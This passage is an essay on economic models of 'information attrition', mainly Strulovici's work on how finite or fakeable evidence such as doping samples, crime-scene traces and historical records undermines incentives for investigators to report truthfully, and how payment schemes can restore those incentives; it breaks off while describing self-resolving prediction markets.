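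Banerjee and Chen prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. Payments can secure the right outcome in every equilibrium unless two facts call for different outcomes and, when one is true, the agents can perfectly imitate the other with no risk that someone's evidence will disprove the pretence. Two agents are enough, and the government pays nothing in equilibrium. So agents who do not care about the truth can reveal a good deal even when their evidence is unreliable. But the theorem assumes that the documents are genuine. If firms could print their own test results, they could imitate any size of deposit.

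### What forgery does to genuine evidence

Forgery makes even genuine evidence less convincing. Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and direct evidence turns up against half of the guilty and none of the innocent. If all such evidence is genuine, finding some proves guilt. But if one police officer in five fabricates it whenever none turns up, evidence appears in 60% of cases with a guilty suspect and 20% with an innocent one, so finding it raises the probability of guilt only to 75%. If every officer did this, evidence would appear in every case and leave the probability at 50%.

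*Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) examines how the risk of fabrication affects the decision to keep waiting for evidence. A prosecutor waits for conclusive evidence, and the officer on the case may be able to fabricate evidence that looks just like real evidence. If officers who can do this are common enough, the prosecutor gains nothing by waiting and might as well drop the case at once. If they are rarer, an officer who can fabricate evidence holds off at first because real evidence may still turn up, and starts fabricating only later, when the prosecutor may soon give up. Late evidence is therefore less reliable than early evidence.

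Boleslavsky's officer wants justice, as the prosecutor does, so he is not a non-ethical agent. But he does not bear the burden when a case takes up the overloaded prosecutor's time, so he is willing to charge a suspect on weaker evidence. Like the truth seekers in Bright's model, he may fabricate evidence because he cares about the outcome.

### Four ways for evidence to run out

To define information attrition exactly, Strulovici represents the stock of evidence as a list of signals. An agent who works has some chance of finding a signal on the list, and any signal he finds is no longer available to later agents. Strulovici calls such signals *disposable*.

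Strulovici names three causes of attrition besides use. Evidence decays, for example when someone stores a sample badly. People also destroy it. In 1973 the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, ordered staff to destroy all documents about MK-Ultra, the agency's programme of mind-control experiments. Finally, further study may become politically impossible. If researchers report that a drug harms trial participants, further trials might be forbidden.

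This last cause can take effect even if the report is false. A researcher who invents evidence of harm may prevent the trials that would expose him. When the signal is disposable, by contrast, a laboratory that invents a result without opening its bottle leaves the evidence intact, but other people may believe that the bottle is empty.

Investigators often do not know how much evidence remains, so finding some can raise their estimate of what is left, even though less is left. Suppose a criminal left ten traces, and a detective who expected only one or two finds one. Nine remain, but the discovery may make him think that many more are left than he had expected. A discovery that contradicts an earlier report may also raise the estimate, by suggesting that the earlier investigator made up the report and left the evidence untouched.

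The table shows how some common kinds of evidence compare on both properties.

| Evidence | Can someone fake it? | Can others examine it again without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored urine or blood | Yes, by swapping samples or inventing results | No, each test uses some up |
| Traces at a crime scene | Yes, by planting them | No |
| DNA copied from a trace | Yes, by planting or synthesising the original | The copies, but not the scene |
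| Video of a crime | Yes | The recording, but not the crime |
| Participants in a psychology experiment | Yes, by inventing data or coaching people | Only with new people |
| Evidence about a historical event | Yes, by false testimony or forged papers | Surviving documents, but not the event |
| A written mathematical proof | A false proof does not survive careful reading | Yes |
| Measurements of the electron's mass | Yes, by inventing a number | Yes, with new measurements |

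Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a laboratory could divide a urine sample into ten portions and test it ten times instead of once. But the sample would still run out eventually, and the next section shows that any fixed limit on the number of tests destroys the agents' incentives.

### Copying a record and repeating an event

A laboratory can copy a tiny trace of DNA many times and store the copies for others to test, which seems to avoid the limit. But Strulovici points out that the copies are only as reliable as the original sample, which someone may have planted, or taken somewhere else and labelled as coming from the scene. In 2010 Frumkin and colleagues showed that one can make blood or saliva with any chosen DNA profile. Chemical marks on the DNA can help to distinguish synthetic from natural samples, but this is difficult.

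Suppose there is a 10% chance that the officer who collected a sample contaminated it. If a thousand laboratories test copies and agree on whose DNA they contain, the sample almost certainly contains that person's DNA, but there is still a 10% chance that the officer contaminated it.

The Phantom of Heilbronn case shows that this can happen without anyone lying. Over fifteen years, police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA in samples from 40 crime scenes and suspected a serial killer. The DNA belonged to a worker at the factory that made the cotton swabs the police used. Retesting the swabs would have given the same misleading result. The 40 matches were not independent evidence, because they shared a source of error.

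Anyone can watch a video again without using it up, but every viewer depends on whoever made it, and a deepfake looks the same on every viewing. A camera that digitally signs its files could prove that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that the people it filmed weren't acting.

So copying gives later investigators unlimited readings, but not unlimited evidence about the original event. It may be possible to pay a series of laboratories to read the copies honestly, as with a mathematical proof. But nobody can tell from their readings whether the first officer collected the sample honestly, so comparing his report with theirs gives him no reason to do so.

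A proof does not have this problem, because the text is what readers want to judge. Who wrote an argument, and why, does not affect whether it is valid. A referee can still declare a proof correct without reading it, but the next reader can examine the same argument.

Physicists do not have to reread the first measurement of a physical constant, such as the electron's mass, because they can make new ones. Strulovici mentions that in quantum mechanics, observing something also disturbs it. This matters for finding out what one electron was doing at a particular moment, but not for measuring the mass, which is the same for every electron. New measurements help only if their errors are independent. If every laboratory bought the same faulty instrument, they would repeat its error, as the police did with the swabs.

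### People who can take part only once

Questions about human psychology fall between these cases. Someone who has taken part in an experiment may behave differently the second time. Strulovici therefore treats participants as disposable signals and argues that attrition limits replication even when the pool of possible participants is large. Strulovici's example is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners. Its leader, Philip Zimbardo, later described telling the guards to create fear and a sense of powerlessness in the prisoners.

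Participant pools can be surprisingly small. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, studied MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace, where many researchers recruited participants. Amazon advertised 500,000 registered workers. Stewart and colleagues used the method ecologists use to count fish, marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. From records of more than 33,000 participants at seven laboratories, they estimated that an average laboratory could reach only about 7,300 workers in any three months. The seven laboratories together could reach about 11,800, because they often drew on the same people. They also cite evidence that effects tend to be smaller when people repeat an experiment.

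If each attempt at an experiment needs 1,000 people who have not seen it before, a pool of 7,300 is enough for seven attempts. Stewart and colleagues warned that a fairly short series of experiments could exhaust the MTurk population. University pools can be even smaller. Aarhus University's COBE Lab has 5,768 active participants, according to its page *Our participant pool*, and researchers there should always try to recruit new people for new projects.

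But new workers keep joining. Stewart and colleagues estimated that about 1,900 joined the average laboratory's MTurk pool every three months, enough for almost two more attempts, and that half of the existing workers left within about seven months. Other pools are much larger. The recruitment company Prolific had more than 330,000 participants who had been active in the previous 90 days, according to Osbourne's *What's New* (2026). A single laboratory may reach only a fraction of them, as with MTurk, but the total is far larger than most experiments need.

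This weakens Strulovici's example. Only so many participants are available today, but there is no obvious limit to how many will eventually be available. Replication of an ordinary experiment on a lasting human trait can therefore continue, though it is slow and expensive, and the evidence is more like evidence about a physical constant than like a urine sample. The example is stronger for experiments that become famous, since people can learn about them without taking part. It is also stronger for questions about small groups, such as patients with a rare disease, or about how people behaved at a particular time. New participants can't show how students in 1971 would have acted without Zimbardo's instructions.

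### The Reichstag fire

On 27 February 1933, a fire destroyed much of the German parliament building, the Reichstag. The Nazis blamed the communists and used the fire to obtain emergency powers and arrest their opponents. A court convicted Marinus van der Lubbe of the arson. Historians have long rejected the story of a communist plot, but they still argue over whether van der Lubbe acted alone or the Nazis were involved.

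Strulovici uses the Reichstag fire to show how several kinds of attrition can combine. The state beheaded van der Lubbe in 1934. Officers of the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, had allegedly taken part in the fire, and the Nazis killed all but one of them that same year in the purge known as the Night of the Long Knives. The physical traces disappeared long ago.

Fritz Tobias also hid evidence about the Reichstag fire. In 1959 and 1960 he published a series of articles arguing that van der Lubbe had acted alone, and most historians accepted this for decades. But Tobias had a sworn statement from 1955 in which Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man, said that he and others had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag when it was already burning. Tobias kept the statement hidden until his death, and a German news organisation published it only in 2019. Strulovici notes that Tobias is suspected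 of wanting to protect former Nazi officers.

The evidence available to historians can grow as well as shrink. In this case it grew at times, because archives opened, a hidden document surfaced and better science let historians learn more from old records. In 2001 Alexander Bahar and Wilfried Kugel concluded from the archives of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, that a group of SA men had set the fire. In 2014 Benjamin Hett drew on recent scientific advances to argue that one man could not have done it alone.

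Even with these gains, researchers cannot repeat the Reichstag fire as they can repeat the measurement of a physical constant. They can study how buildings burn as often as they like, but to apply the results to the Reichstag they need to know how that fire spread, and they can learn this only from what people recorded or preserved. Archives can also contain lies, and opening them does not create new witnesses. Strulovici considers Lennings's statement the strongest evidence of Nazi involvement. It is unclear what Lennings stood to gain by making it, except perhaps the satisfaction of setting the record straight, and nobody can question him now.

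## Why successive investigators learn nothing when evidence can run out

Strulovici's argument starts with the second of the federation's two laboratories. It has the last bottle, so nobody can contradict it, and it reports whichever result suits it without testing its sample.

The first laboratory's payment can depend on both reports, but the second report carries no information about the athlete. Suppose the federation pays the first laboratory 1,000 if the second agrees with it, and the second writes "doped" 70% of the time without testing. The first laboratory then earns 700 on average if it also skips the test and always writes "doped". If it tests and reports honestly, and half of all results are positive, it earns 500 on average and pays 100 for the test. Raising the payment widens the gap. According to Strulovici, the outcome is the same with three or more laboratories in sequence,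 whatever rule the federation uses to convict, such as a majority vote.

The second laboratory can punish the first. If the federation pays it a flat fee, it loses nothing by writing whichever word would hurt the first laboratory. In other games, this power is often enough to sustain cooperation. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, showed that players can cooperate through a long but finite series of rounds if the final stage has several equilibria and the worse ones are bad enough to serve as threats. Those players can see what everyone did in earlier rounds, but the second laboratory cannot see whether the first tested its sample, so it cannot reserve the punishment for shirking.

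### A thousand bottles

Now suppose that the athlete filled 1,000 bottles and that laboratories can test each bottle once. Even then, no laboratory will test. A laboratory will test only if a later one might test too, since otherwise it is in the same position as the laboratory with the last bottle. The later laboratory needs a third that might test after it, and so on. If laboratories ever started testing, they might reach a point where almost certainly no more than one bottle was left and somebody still had to test. Nobody would test at that point, so the laboratory before it would have no reason to test either, and the same reasoning leads back to the first laboratory.

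Strulovici calls this *virtual attrition*. Because the laboratories foresee a shortage, they run no tests, so the shortage never happens and all 1,000 bottles stay full. The federation cannot solve the problem by collecting more bottles, because even a million would stay full.

This differs from *herding*, where people ignore their own evidence and follow the crowd. In standard models, herding starts only after earlier agents have revealed a good deal of information, whereas in Strulovici's model even the first agent reveals nothing.

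### The general model

The bottles are a special case because everyone knows how many there were at the start. Strulovici's model also covers investigations in which nobody knows how much evidence exists or how much of it earlier investigators have used.

The list of signals has a random length, which may be infinite, and the signals may be related to one another in any way. The agents share the same initial beliefs about the list. A new agent arrives in each round, with no limit on the number of rounds, and privately decides whether to work, at a cost c > 0, or to shirk. If he works and at least one signal remains, he finds one and uses it up with probability λ, where 0 < λ ≤ 1.

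He then publishes a report, chosen freely from a finite list of messages and possibly at random. Later agents see only the report.

An investigator's payoff, not counting his effort, lies between −P, the worst punishment, and R, the best reward. Within these limits, it can depend in any way on the whole series of reports. The federation can even choose at random which later report to compare with his. Strulovici leaves out decay and deliberate destruction of evidence because they would only make learning harder.

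### Theorem 1

Let F(k) be the probability, before anyone investigates, that there are at least k signals. Under Strulovici's Theorem 1, with R, P, c and λ fixed, each whole number k has a positive threshold. If F(k) is below its threshold for even one k, every equilibrium is uninformative, meaning that no agent ever works with positive probability.

With 1,000 bottles, F(1,001) is zero, which is below any positive threshold. The theorem therefore applies to every supply with a fixed upper limit, however high. Larger rewards can lower the thresholds, but never to zero.

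Theorem 1 covers every payment rule within the limits and every equilibrium under each rule. This is much stronger than showing that nobody works under one particular rule, which is easy to do with a flat fee. But the theorem gives only a necessary condition for learning, so the agents may still learn nothing even if every F(k) is above its threshold.

### Why there is no last investigator to start from

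The argument about 1,000 bottles resembles *backward induction*, where one works out what the last player will do, then the player before, and so on. Backward induction is sometimes enough. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), Strulovici studied a chain of monitors in which each checks the one before. The chain ends as soon as a monitor reports no wrongdoing, so only one series of reports leads to any given round. If the tenth monitor never investigates truthfully, the ninth has no reason to do so, and neither does the eighth.

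Agents who use up evidence in secret do not have such a fixed order. Suppose there are two bottles and a long queue of laboratories, each of which tests with a small probability. A laboratory that tests does not know whether another full bottle remains. It can hope that everyone before it shirked, so that a bottle is left for somebody after it, and its successors can hope the same. Nobody can be sure in any round that all the work is over. The proof has to show that these hopes cannot sustain one another.

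The number of agents who work may also depend on what they report. In *Mediated truth* (2017), an early draft, Strulovici pointed out that an investigator might be able to close a case by reporting that he found nothing, or keep it open by claiming a discovery. Agents also don't necessarily grow steadily more pessimistic about how much evidence is left, since a discovery can suggest that there is more to find. Even a report of nothing need not discourage them, because if everyone knows that at least two pieces of evidence exist, a first investigator who reports nothing has either shirked or been unlucky.

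The draft also explains why one should expect learning to fail anyway. If real evidence keeps turning up, finding more eventually becomes too unlikely to justify a search. If a long time passes without any, that also suggests none is left. In *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (2016), Strulovici had applied a similar idea to guilt. As more monitors find nothing against a suspect, he becomes less likely to be guilty, until reopening the case is no longer worthwhile.

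### The proof for a single signal

Strulovici first adds the same amount to all payoffs so that they run from 0 to R. This changes nobody's choices, and R is now the difference between the best and worst outcomes. In the following example, R is 1,000 and c is 100.

An agent must decide whether to work when the evidence may already be gone. If it is gone, he will find nothing, and he could have sent the same report without looking. Working can therefore help him only if a signal remains, and then by at most R. So he works only if the chance that a signal remains is at least c/R, the threshold for k = 1, which is 10% here.

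Suppose everyone knows that at most one full bottle is left and that testing a full bottle always gives a result. Suppose also, contrary to the theorem, that laboratories sometimes test. Then there must be a minimum chance of a full bottle below which no laboratory tests. Suppose this minimum is 40%, and a laboratory tests when the chance is 40.01%.

There is at most one full bottle, and none remains after a test. The public cannot see the tests, but it knows how often each laboratory tests in equilibrium. Its estimate of the chance that a full bottle remains therefore falls, on average, whenever a laboratory may have tested. No report can raise the estimate, because there is at most one bottle. Once the estimate is below 40%, nobody tests again, so it can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points while testing continues.

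A report that ends all testing could lower the estimate much further. But a laboratory that sends such a report gains nothing from having tested, since the later reports would have been the same if it had sent that report without testing. To recover its cost, it must expect at least one test in ten (c/R again) to lead to a report after which somebody may still test. Only the falls in the estimate after these reports count towards the total of 0.01 points.

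This total limits the amount of testing. If a laboratory tests with probability γ, these reports lower the estimate by at least γ × 10% × 40% on average, or 4% of γ. Since all these falls add up to at most 0.01 percentage points on average, the testing probabilities of all later laboratories add up to at most 0.25% on average. The laboratory at 40.01% therefore has at most a 0.25% chance that anyone will test after it. Its own test can earn it at most 0.25% of 1,000, or 2.50, but costs 100, so it does not test, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction follows from any other minimum above zero, and the minimum cannot be below 10%, so nobody ever tests.

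The argument also applies to a scheme in which a later laboratory checks whether the bottle is empty. An empty bottle would show that somebody had tested its contents, so the federation could reward the earlier laboratory. But checking the bottle also costs something, and the later laboratory would need its own reason to do it.

### From one signal to many

Strulovici extends the result from k signals to k + 1. Suppose that the thresholds up to k are in place, and that an agent works even though there is almost no chance that more than k signals remain. If exactly k remain and he finds one, fewer than k are left. Discoveries must therefore lower the public's estimate that at least k remain. When λ = 1, Strulovici's main inequality is

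β ≤ C × D / (F(k) − C × F(k + 1)), with C = 2R/c.

β is the chance that the agent discovers a signal, and F(k) is now the public's current estimate of the chance that at least k signals remain. D is the expected fall in F(k), counting only reports after which somebody may still work. The inequality applies whenever F(k) is more than C times F(k + 1). C is 20 in the example, and 2R/(cλ(1 − λ)) if searches can fail.

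The falls again have a limited total, because the estimate cannot drop below the minimum at which agents work. Strulovici chooses an agent for whom the estimate is already close to that minimum. It has little room left to fall, so later discoveries must be rare. Agents work only when the chance that a signal remains is at least c/R, so at least a share λc/R of their searches succeed. Since later discoveries are rare, later work must be rare too. Later agents are then too unlikely to check the chosen agent's report for his own work to be worthwhile.

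With more than one signal, the estimates can also rise, because finding one signal may make further evidence seem more likely. Strulovici addresses this with *Doob's inequality*, a general limit on how far a rational estimate is likely to rise. If an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that more than k signals remain, the chance that this estimate will ever reach one in 10,000 is at most 1%. Agents therefore cannot count on such a rise to restore their incentives.

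### Witnesses who learn for free

The proof depends on the cost of looking. A witness such as the teammate who walks in on an injection doesn't bear that cost. If his payoff is the same for either message, he loses nothing by telling the truth. Strulovici therefore gives each witness a small, private, random taste for each message, independent of the fact and of everything else in the model. These tastes vary continuously, with a limit on how closely they cluster around any value, so the witness is almost never exactly indifferent.

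The last witness then writes the word he likes best, whatever he saw. An earlier witness might worry that a later report will contradict his, but this can change what he writes only if he likes the two words almost equally. Suppose that payoffs again have a range of 1,000, and that his preference for "doped" over "clean" is spread evenly over a range of 1,000. If there is a chance z that some later report will depend on the evidence, what he saw can shift the comparison between the two words by at most 2z × 1,000. His report therefore depends on what he saw with a probability of at most 2z.

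Suppose also that so little evidence remains that no investigator works, and that the chance of another witness is never more than 9%. Let p be the highest probability with which the truth decides any witness's report. By Strulovici's calculation, z is then at most about 11% of p, so the truth decides each witness's report with probability less than a quarter of p. This bound also applies to the most truthful witness, whose probability is p, so p must be zero.

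Theorem 3 extends this to any mixture of investigators and witnesses. Each F(k) again has a threshold above zero, and if F(k) is below its threshold for any k, no report from either kind of agent ever depends on the evidence. When there are unlikely to be more than k signals, the first witness to appear uses one, which leaves too few for anyone after him to report informatively. He then has no reason to base his report on the truth either. Only the investigators before him remain, and Theorem 1 applies to them.

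The theorem also requires the number of signals to be independent of their content and to have an *increasing hazard rate*, meaning that the more signals there have been, the more likely it is that the latest was the last. A witness's signal then never raises the probability that more remain. Without this assumption, the supply of signals might be equally likely to be finite or infinite, and a witness's signal might reveal that it was infinite. The federation could then design payments that make later investigators honest.

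Economists often use small random tastes to test whether an equilibrium is robust. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) applied this test to games in which players remember only a limited part of the past. They found that only *Markov* equilibria survive, where players ignore any part of the past that no longer affects their payoffs. Strulovici's witness similarly ignores what he saw, because it has no effect on his payoff.

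The assumption is more doubtful as a description of real witnesses. It allows a witness to prefer one word to another, but not to prefer a word because it is true. If telling the truth were worth just 10 to the teammate, it would decide his report in about 2% of cases, and Theorem 3 would no longer apply.

### Supplies without a fixed limit

Theorem 1 gives a definite answer for any supply with a fixed limit. For other supplies, the answer depends on how fast F(k) falls compared with the thresholds, and Strulovici gives a number only for the first threshold. The proof shows that the others are above zero, but not how large they are.

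The constants in the proof are extreme. To limit how far estimates can rise, Strulovici uses a factor G, with √G = 128R³/c³ when every search succeeds (λ = 1). If R = 10c, √G is 128,000 and G is about 16 billion, so the step from one signal to two covers only cases where the chance of a second signal is below about two in 10²¹. If searches can fail, √G is multiplied by 1/(λ²(1 − λ)). It is then about 13 million when 99% of searches succeed, compared with 128,000 when all of them do. This jump comes from the method of proof, not the agents' incentives, so the true thresholds may be far higher than the proof can show.

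Suppose the number of traces a burglar leaves follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of five. The number has no upper limit, but very large values are extremely unlikely. Theorem 1 does not settle whether investigators can learn anything in this case, because F(k) and the thresholds may both shrink towards zero and the proof does not show which shrinks faster.

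Strulovici's 2017 draft used a different condition, *asymptotic scarcity*: given that k pieces of evidence exist, the chance that more exist must approach zero as k grows, whatever those pieces are. The burglar's traces meet this condition. If there are at least 49 traces, the chance of a fiftieth is just under 10%, and the chance of another keeps falling as the number grows. With R = 10c, an investigator who knew that others had found 49 would not look for another. The draft concludes that, under this condition, reports do not depend on the fact in any equilibrium. Its model is slightly different, since a search can uncover several pieces at once and fabricating evidence may cost something, though less than working.

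This conclusion is less secure than Theorem 1. Strulovici marked the draft "Very Preliminary", and its proof treats several small quantities as negligible without working out exact limits for them. The 2020 paper uses the thresholds instead and does not repeat the claim, so only the draft supports the answer for the burglar's traces.

The average amount of evidence is a poor guide to whether agents can learn. If everyone knows that there are exactly a million signals, no payment rule can support honest work. But suppose the supply is *geometric*, with an even chance of another signal however many the agents have found. Large enough payments can then support honest work, even though the supply averages only two signals.

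Repeated games have a similar borderline. Benoît and Krishna describe a game in which two players each get 2 in every round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets x and the other loses 3. The game may go on forever, but the chance of another round falls towards one half. Once it is close to one half, cooperating from then on is worth about 2 + 1 + ½ + …, or 4. If x is 5, cheating is better, and cooperation unravels back to the first round. If x is 4, the players can cooperate from the start, as long as the chance of another round falls slowly enough.

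A game with no fixed end can unravel as if it had one, and whether it does can depend on the payoffs. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the chance of another round falls to zero. For an important class of these games, they found the exact condition under which players can do better than the one-round outcome. Strulovici gives no equally exact condition for the case where evidence can run out.

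### When the end is very far away

The second laboratory would certainly face the temptation that Strulovici describes if there were only two bottles, but with 1,000 bottles the argument depends on events that would almost never happen. Suppose that doping is as likely as not, that each test is right 90% of the time, and that the federation uses a payment scheme designed for unlimited evidence. Testing stops once the public is at least 99% sure either way. This takes fewer than four tests on average, and the chance of needing all 1,000 bottles is less than one in 10²⁸⁰.

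If all the laboratories followed this scheme, only one near the end of the supply would gain much by shirking, and the supply would almost certainly never run that low. The scheme is still not an equilibrium, because the laboratory with the last bottle would shirk if its turn came, so the one before it would shirk too, and so on back to the first.

The same gap appears when two people play a game like Benoît and Krishna's a fixed number of times. In theory they should cheat from the start, but in practice people often cooperate and stop only near the end. Benoît and Krishna think some models with a fixed end fit this behaviour better than models of an endless game. In those fixed-end models, players accept slightly less than the best possible payoff or are unsure what the other player is like.

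Laboratories could follow the federation's scheme with 1,000 bottles if they ignored extremely unlikely gains. With two bottles, ignoring small gains would help only if the second laboratory ignored the whole cost of its test. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for a doping control with two samples than for a large store of evidence, although the result is the same for both in exact equilibrium.

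### The same agents reporting in turns

In Strulovici's model, each agent investigates only once. Real investigators often come back to a question, as when two historians answer each other's books over many years. Each then knows things about the supply of evidence that the other does not. A historian who has secretly used up most of an archive knows his rival has little left to find, while the rival may think the archive is almost untouched.

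This makes the analysis harder, because the first historian must consider how much evidence his rival thinks is left, what the rival takes him to believe about that, and so on. Unlike in the case where every agent is new, the public reports alone are not enough to work out what each agent believes about the remaining evidence. Strulovici expects attrition to have much the same effect here but leaves the question open.

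## How successive investigators can be paid to be truthful when evidence keeps coming

If new evidence is always available, no laboratory needs to have the last bottle. The federation can then pay each laboratory for agreeing with later reports, because later laboratories have evidence to find and may have a reason to look for it.

Strulovici proves that such payments can work for a question with two possible answers. In his model, every investigator who works gets a signal that is right with a known probability above one half. This probability is the same for all signals, and their errors are independent. He shows (Proposition 1) that for any two levels of confidence short of certainty, one for each answer, some schedule of rewards and fines of limited size has an equilibrium in which every investigator works and reports what he finds until the public reaches the level set for one of the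 answers. After that, nobody works.

The schedule compares each report with what the public believes when the inquiry stops. An investigator gets a reward if the final belief favours the answer he gave, and pays a fine if it favours the other one. The federation can calculate the final belief from the reports, so the payments never depend on the fact itself, and the investigators can be entirely non-ethical. The fine is the same for everybody, while the reward depends on what the public believed just before the report. The reward is just large enough that an investigator who makes up a report earns nothing on average, whichever answer he gives.

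### Three reports ahead

Suppose the federation wants to know whether a legal supplement improves sprint times. Any laboratory can run a trial with new volunteers. Each trial costs 100 and gives the right answer two times in three. At the start, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each honest report doubles the odds of the answer it favours, so the odds depend only on how many more reports favour one answer than the other. The inquiry stops when one answer is three reports ahead, which puts its probability at 8/9.

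If the first laboratory writes "yes", that answer leads by one. If the supplement works, later laboratories are twice as likely to report "yes" as "no", and "yes" gets three ahead before "no" does with probability 20/21. If the supplement does not work, that probability is 5/21. Both figures come from the standard formula for the chance that a gambler reaches a target before going broke.

A laboratory that made up its "yes" still thinks the two cases equally likely, so it puts the probability that the final verdict will agree with it at 25/42, or about 60%. A laboratory whose trial came out positive thinks it 2/3 likely that the supplement works, so it puts the probability of agreement at 5/7, or about 71%.

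If the fine is Q, a made-up "yes" breaks even when the reward is 0.68Q, since 25/42 × 0.68Q equals 17/42 × Q. With that reward, a real "yes" earns 5/7 × 0.68Q − 2/7 × Q, which is 0.2Q. A real "no" earns the same, because the two answers start out equally likely. Running the trial therefore earns 0.2Q before costs, while guessing earns nothing. At a fine of 500, five times the cost of the trial, the laboratory is indifferent between the two, and any higher fine makes it prefer to run the trial.

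The table gives the payments for a fine of 500. The figures are the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

| Lead before the report | Report | Chance of agreeing with the verdict if made up | The same if real | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Yes" or "no" | 60% | 71% | 340 |
| "Yes" by one | "Yes" | 82% | 89% | 110 |
| "Yes" by one | "No" | 37% | 50% | 850 |
| "Yes" by two | "Yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
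| "Yes" by two | "No" | 19% | 29% | 2,125 |

An honest trial earns 0.2Q on average at every stage. When "yes" leads by one, a real "yes" has probability 5/9 and earns 0.08Q, while a real "no" has probability 4/9 and earns 0.35Q. When "yes" leads by two, a real "no" has probability 2/5 and earns 0.5Q. The largest reward, 4.25Q, goes to a laboratory whose answer contradicts a lead of two but matches the eventual verdict. These figures may not match Strulovici's appendix, because its formula for the payoff from working contains misprints. In particular, the chance of a fine after a real first answer should be based on the investigator's belief after he has seen his signal.

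The scheme avoids the problem of the last investigator because whoever turns out to be last did not know it when he decided to work. For example, if a laboratory facing a lead of two writes "yes", the inquiry ends and it gets nothing, whether or not it ran the trial. It runs the trial only because the result may be negative. A "no" keeps the inquiry open, and later laboratories are more likely to support a real "no" than an invented one.

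The inquiry takes seven trials on average. With a fine of 500, the federation spends 700 on average, which just covers the laboratories' costs. But individual laboratories face considerable risk, since an honest first laboratory pays the fine two times in seven. If the federation cannot collect fines, it can add 500 to every payment. This changes nobody's choices, but it raises the average bill to 4,200.

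### The price of being surer

The final verdict is wrong one time in nine, and nobody will correct the error, because no laboratory has a reason to run another trial once the inquiry has stopped. The federation can reduce this risk by waiting for a longer lead. The next table shows what this costs, again for trials that cost 100.

| Lead that ends the inquiry | Chance that the verdict is wrong | Average number of trials | Fine | Largest reward |
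|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 9 | 7 | 500 | 2,125 |
| Five | 1 in 33 | 14 | 340 | about 6,900 |
| Seven | 1 in 129 | 21 | about 310 | about 26,100 |

The fine falls, because the verdict is a better stand-in for the truth when more laboratories are still to come. The largest reward grows without limit, because the verdict is so unlikely to agree with a laboratory that contradicts a lead of six that only a huge prize can make up for the likely fine. Strulovici's result therefore allows any degree of confidence but not certainty. The federation must have the money for a prize that it will rarely have to pay, and it must persuade the laboratories that it would pay, perhaps years later, for a report that had seemed absurd when it was made.

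### Sponsors and private opinions

The payments can also outweigh a known bias. Suppose the manufacturer sponsors every laboratory, and each one gains 1,000 if the final verdict is "yes". The temptation to cheat is strongest when "yes" leads by two. Writing "yes" without a trial then makes that verdict certain, whereas an honest trial leaves its probability at about 89%. Cheating therefore gains the laboratory about 114 on average, plus the 100 it saves by not running the trial. A fine of 1,072, with rewards in proportion, is enough to make honest work the best choice at every stage. But the federation has to know how large the bias is. If the manufacturer secretly promised 10,000, this fine would be far too small.

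A laboratory is harder to keep truthful when it has a strong opinion of its own. Strulovici assumes that all investigators start from the same beliefs. Suppose instead that the first laboratory privately thinks it 80% likely that the supplement works, while everybody else thinks 50%. It then expects to earn 0.36Q by writing "yes" without a trial, but only 0.2Q minus the cost by running an honest trial. Raising the fine does not help, because it raises both amounts. Under this rule, no fine will make a laboratory run the trial once its private estimate is above two thirds, because it would still think "yes" more likely even after a negative result. Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysts, who want to look competent, ignore their own readings for much the same reason.

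The federation must also know how reliable the trials are, or it will set the rewards wrongly. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a payer who has to learn the distribution of the agents' observations from repeated rounds of reports. The agents can lie or skip the work, as Strulovici's can, but they care only about the current round's reward. A laboratory would have another reason to distort its reports if it expected them to affect later payments.

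### Evidence that may end at any time

The supply of evidence does not have to be infinite. Strulovici's Theorem 2 covers a geometric supply, in which the chance of another signal stays constant. For any chance above zero, some version of the model with large enough payments has an informative equilibrium.

Suppose at least one signal exists, and after each one is found there is a 90% chance that another exists. There are then ten signals on average, far fewer than the 1,000 bottles from which nobody could learn anything. But however many signals investigators have found, they still expect nine more on average, so no stage looks like the end.

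Strulovici changes the payment rule slightly for this case. An investigator who finds nothing says so and gets nothing. The inquiry then ends without a verdict, so earlier investigators get nothing either. Someone who shirks and claims to have found nothing also earns zero, so he does no better than someone who invents a result. Since the inquiry may end before anyone gets paid, the rewards and fines have to be larger.

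In the example with a stopping lead of three, the inquiry reaches a verdict about 59% of the time if the chance of another signal is 90%. A single fine for all stages would then have to be about 1,230 instead of 500, and the largest reward about 7,400. Theorem 2 also covers a 50% chance of another signal, but hardly any federation could afford the scheme in that case. Only one inquiry in ten would reach a verdict, and the fine would have to be about 48,600 for trials that cost 100.

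Failed searches are much less of a problem when the evidence is unlimited. If half of all searches find nothing, doubling the payments restores the incentive, because the inquiry can continue with the next investigator.

Few natural stocks of evidence behave like a geometric supply. The burglar's traces, for instance, do not. The assumption fits better when something external ends the supply. Strulovici notes that a geometric supply can arise when evidence decays. For example, a laboratory may have far more frozen samples than anyone will use, in a freezer that has a 10% chance of breaking down before each test. The researchers will probably lose the samples fairly soon, but they never know that a test will be the last.

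### A market that the last forecast settles

A random ending is also central to a design from computer science. In an ordinary *prediction market*, people trade on an event or state probabilities for it, and the organiser pays them once the outcome is public. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market for questions whose answers nobody will ever see.

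Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal, sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the organiser treats the final forecast as if it were the truth and scores the earlier ones against it. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

The score measures how much a forecaster improved on the previous forecast. If the final probability of "yes" is r, a forecaster who moved it from p to q scores r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For example, a forecaster who raises the probability from 50% to 67% scores about 0.21 if the final probability is 89%, and about −0.33 if it is 11%.

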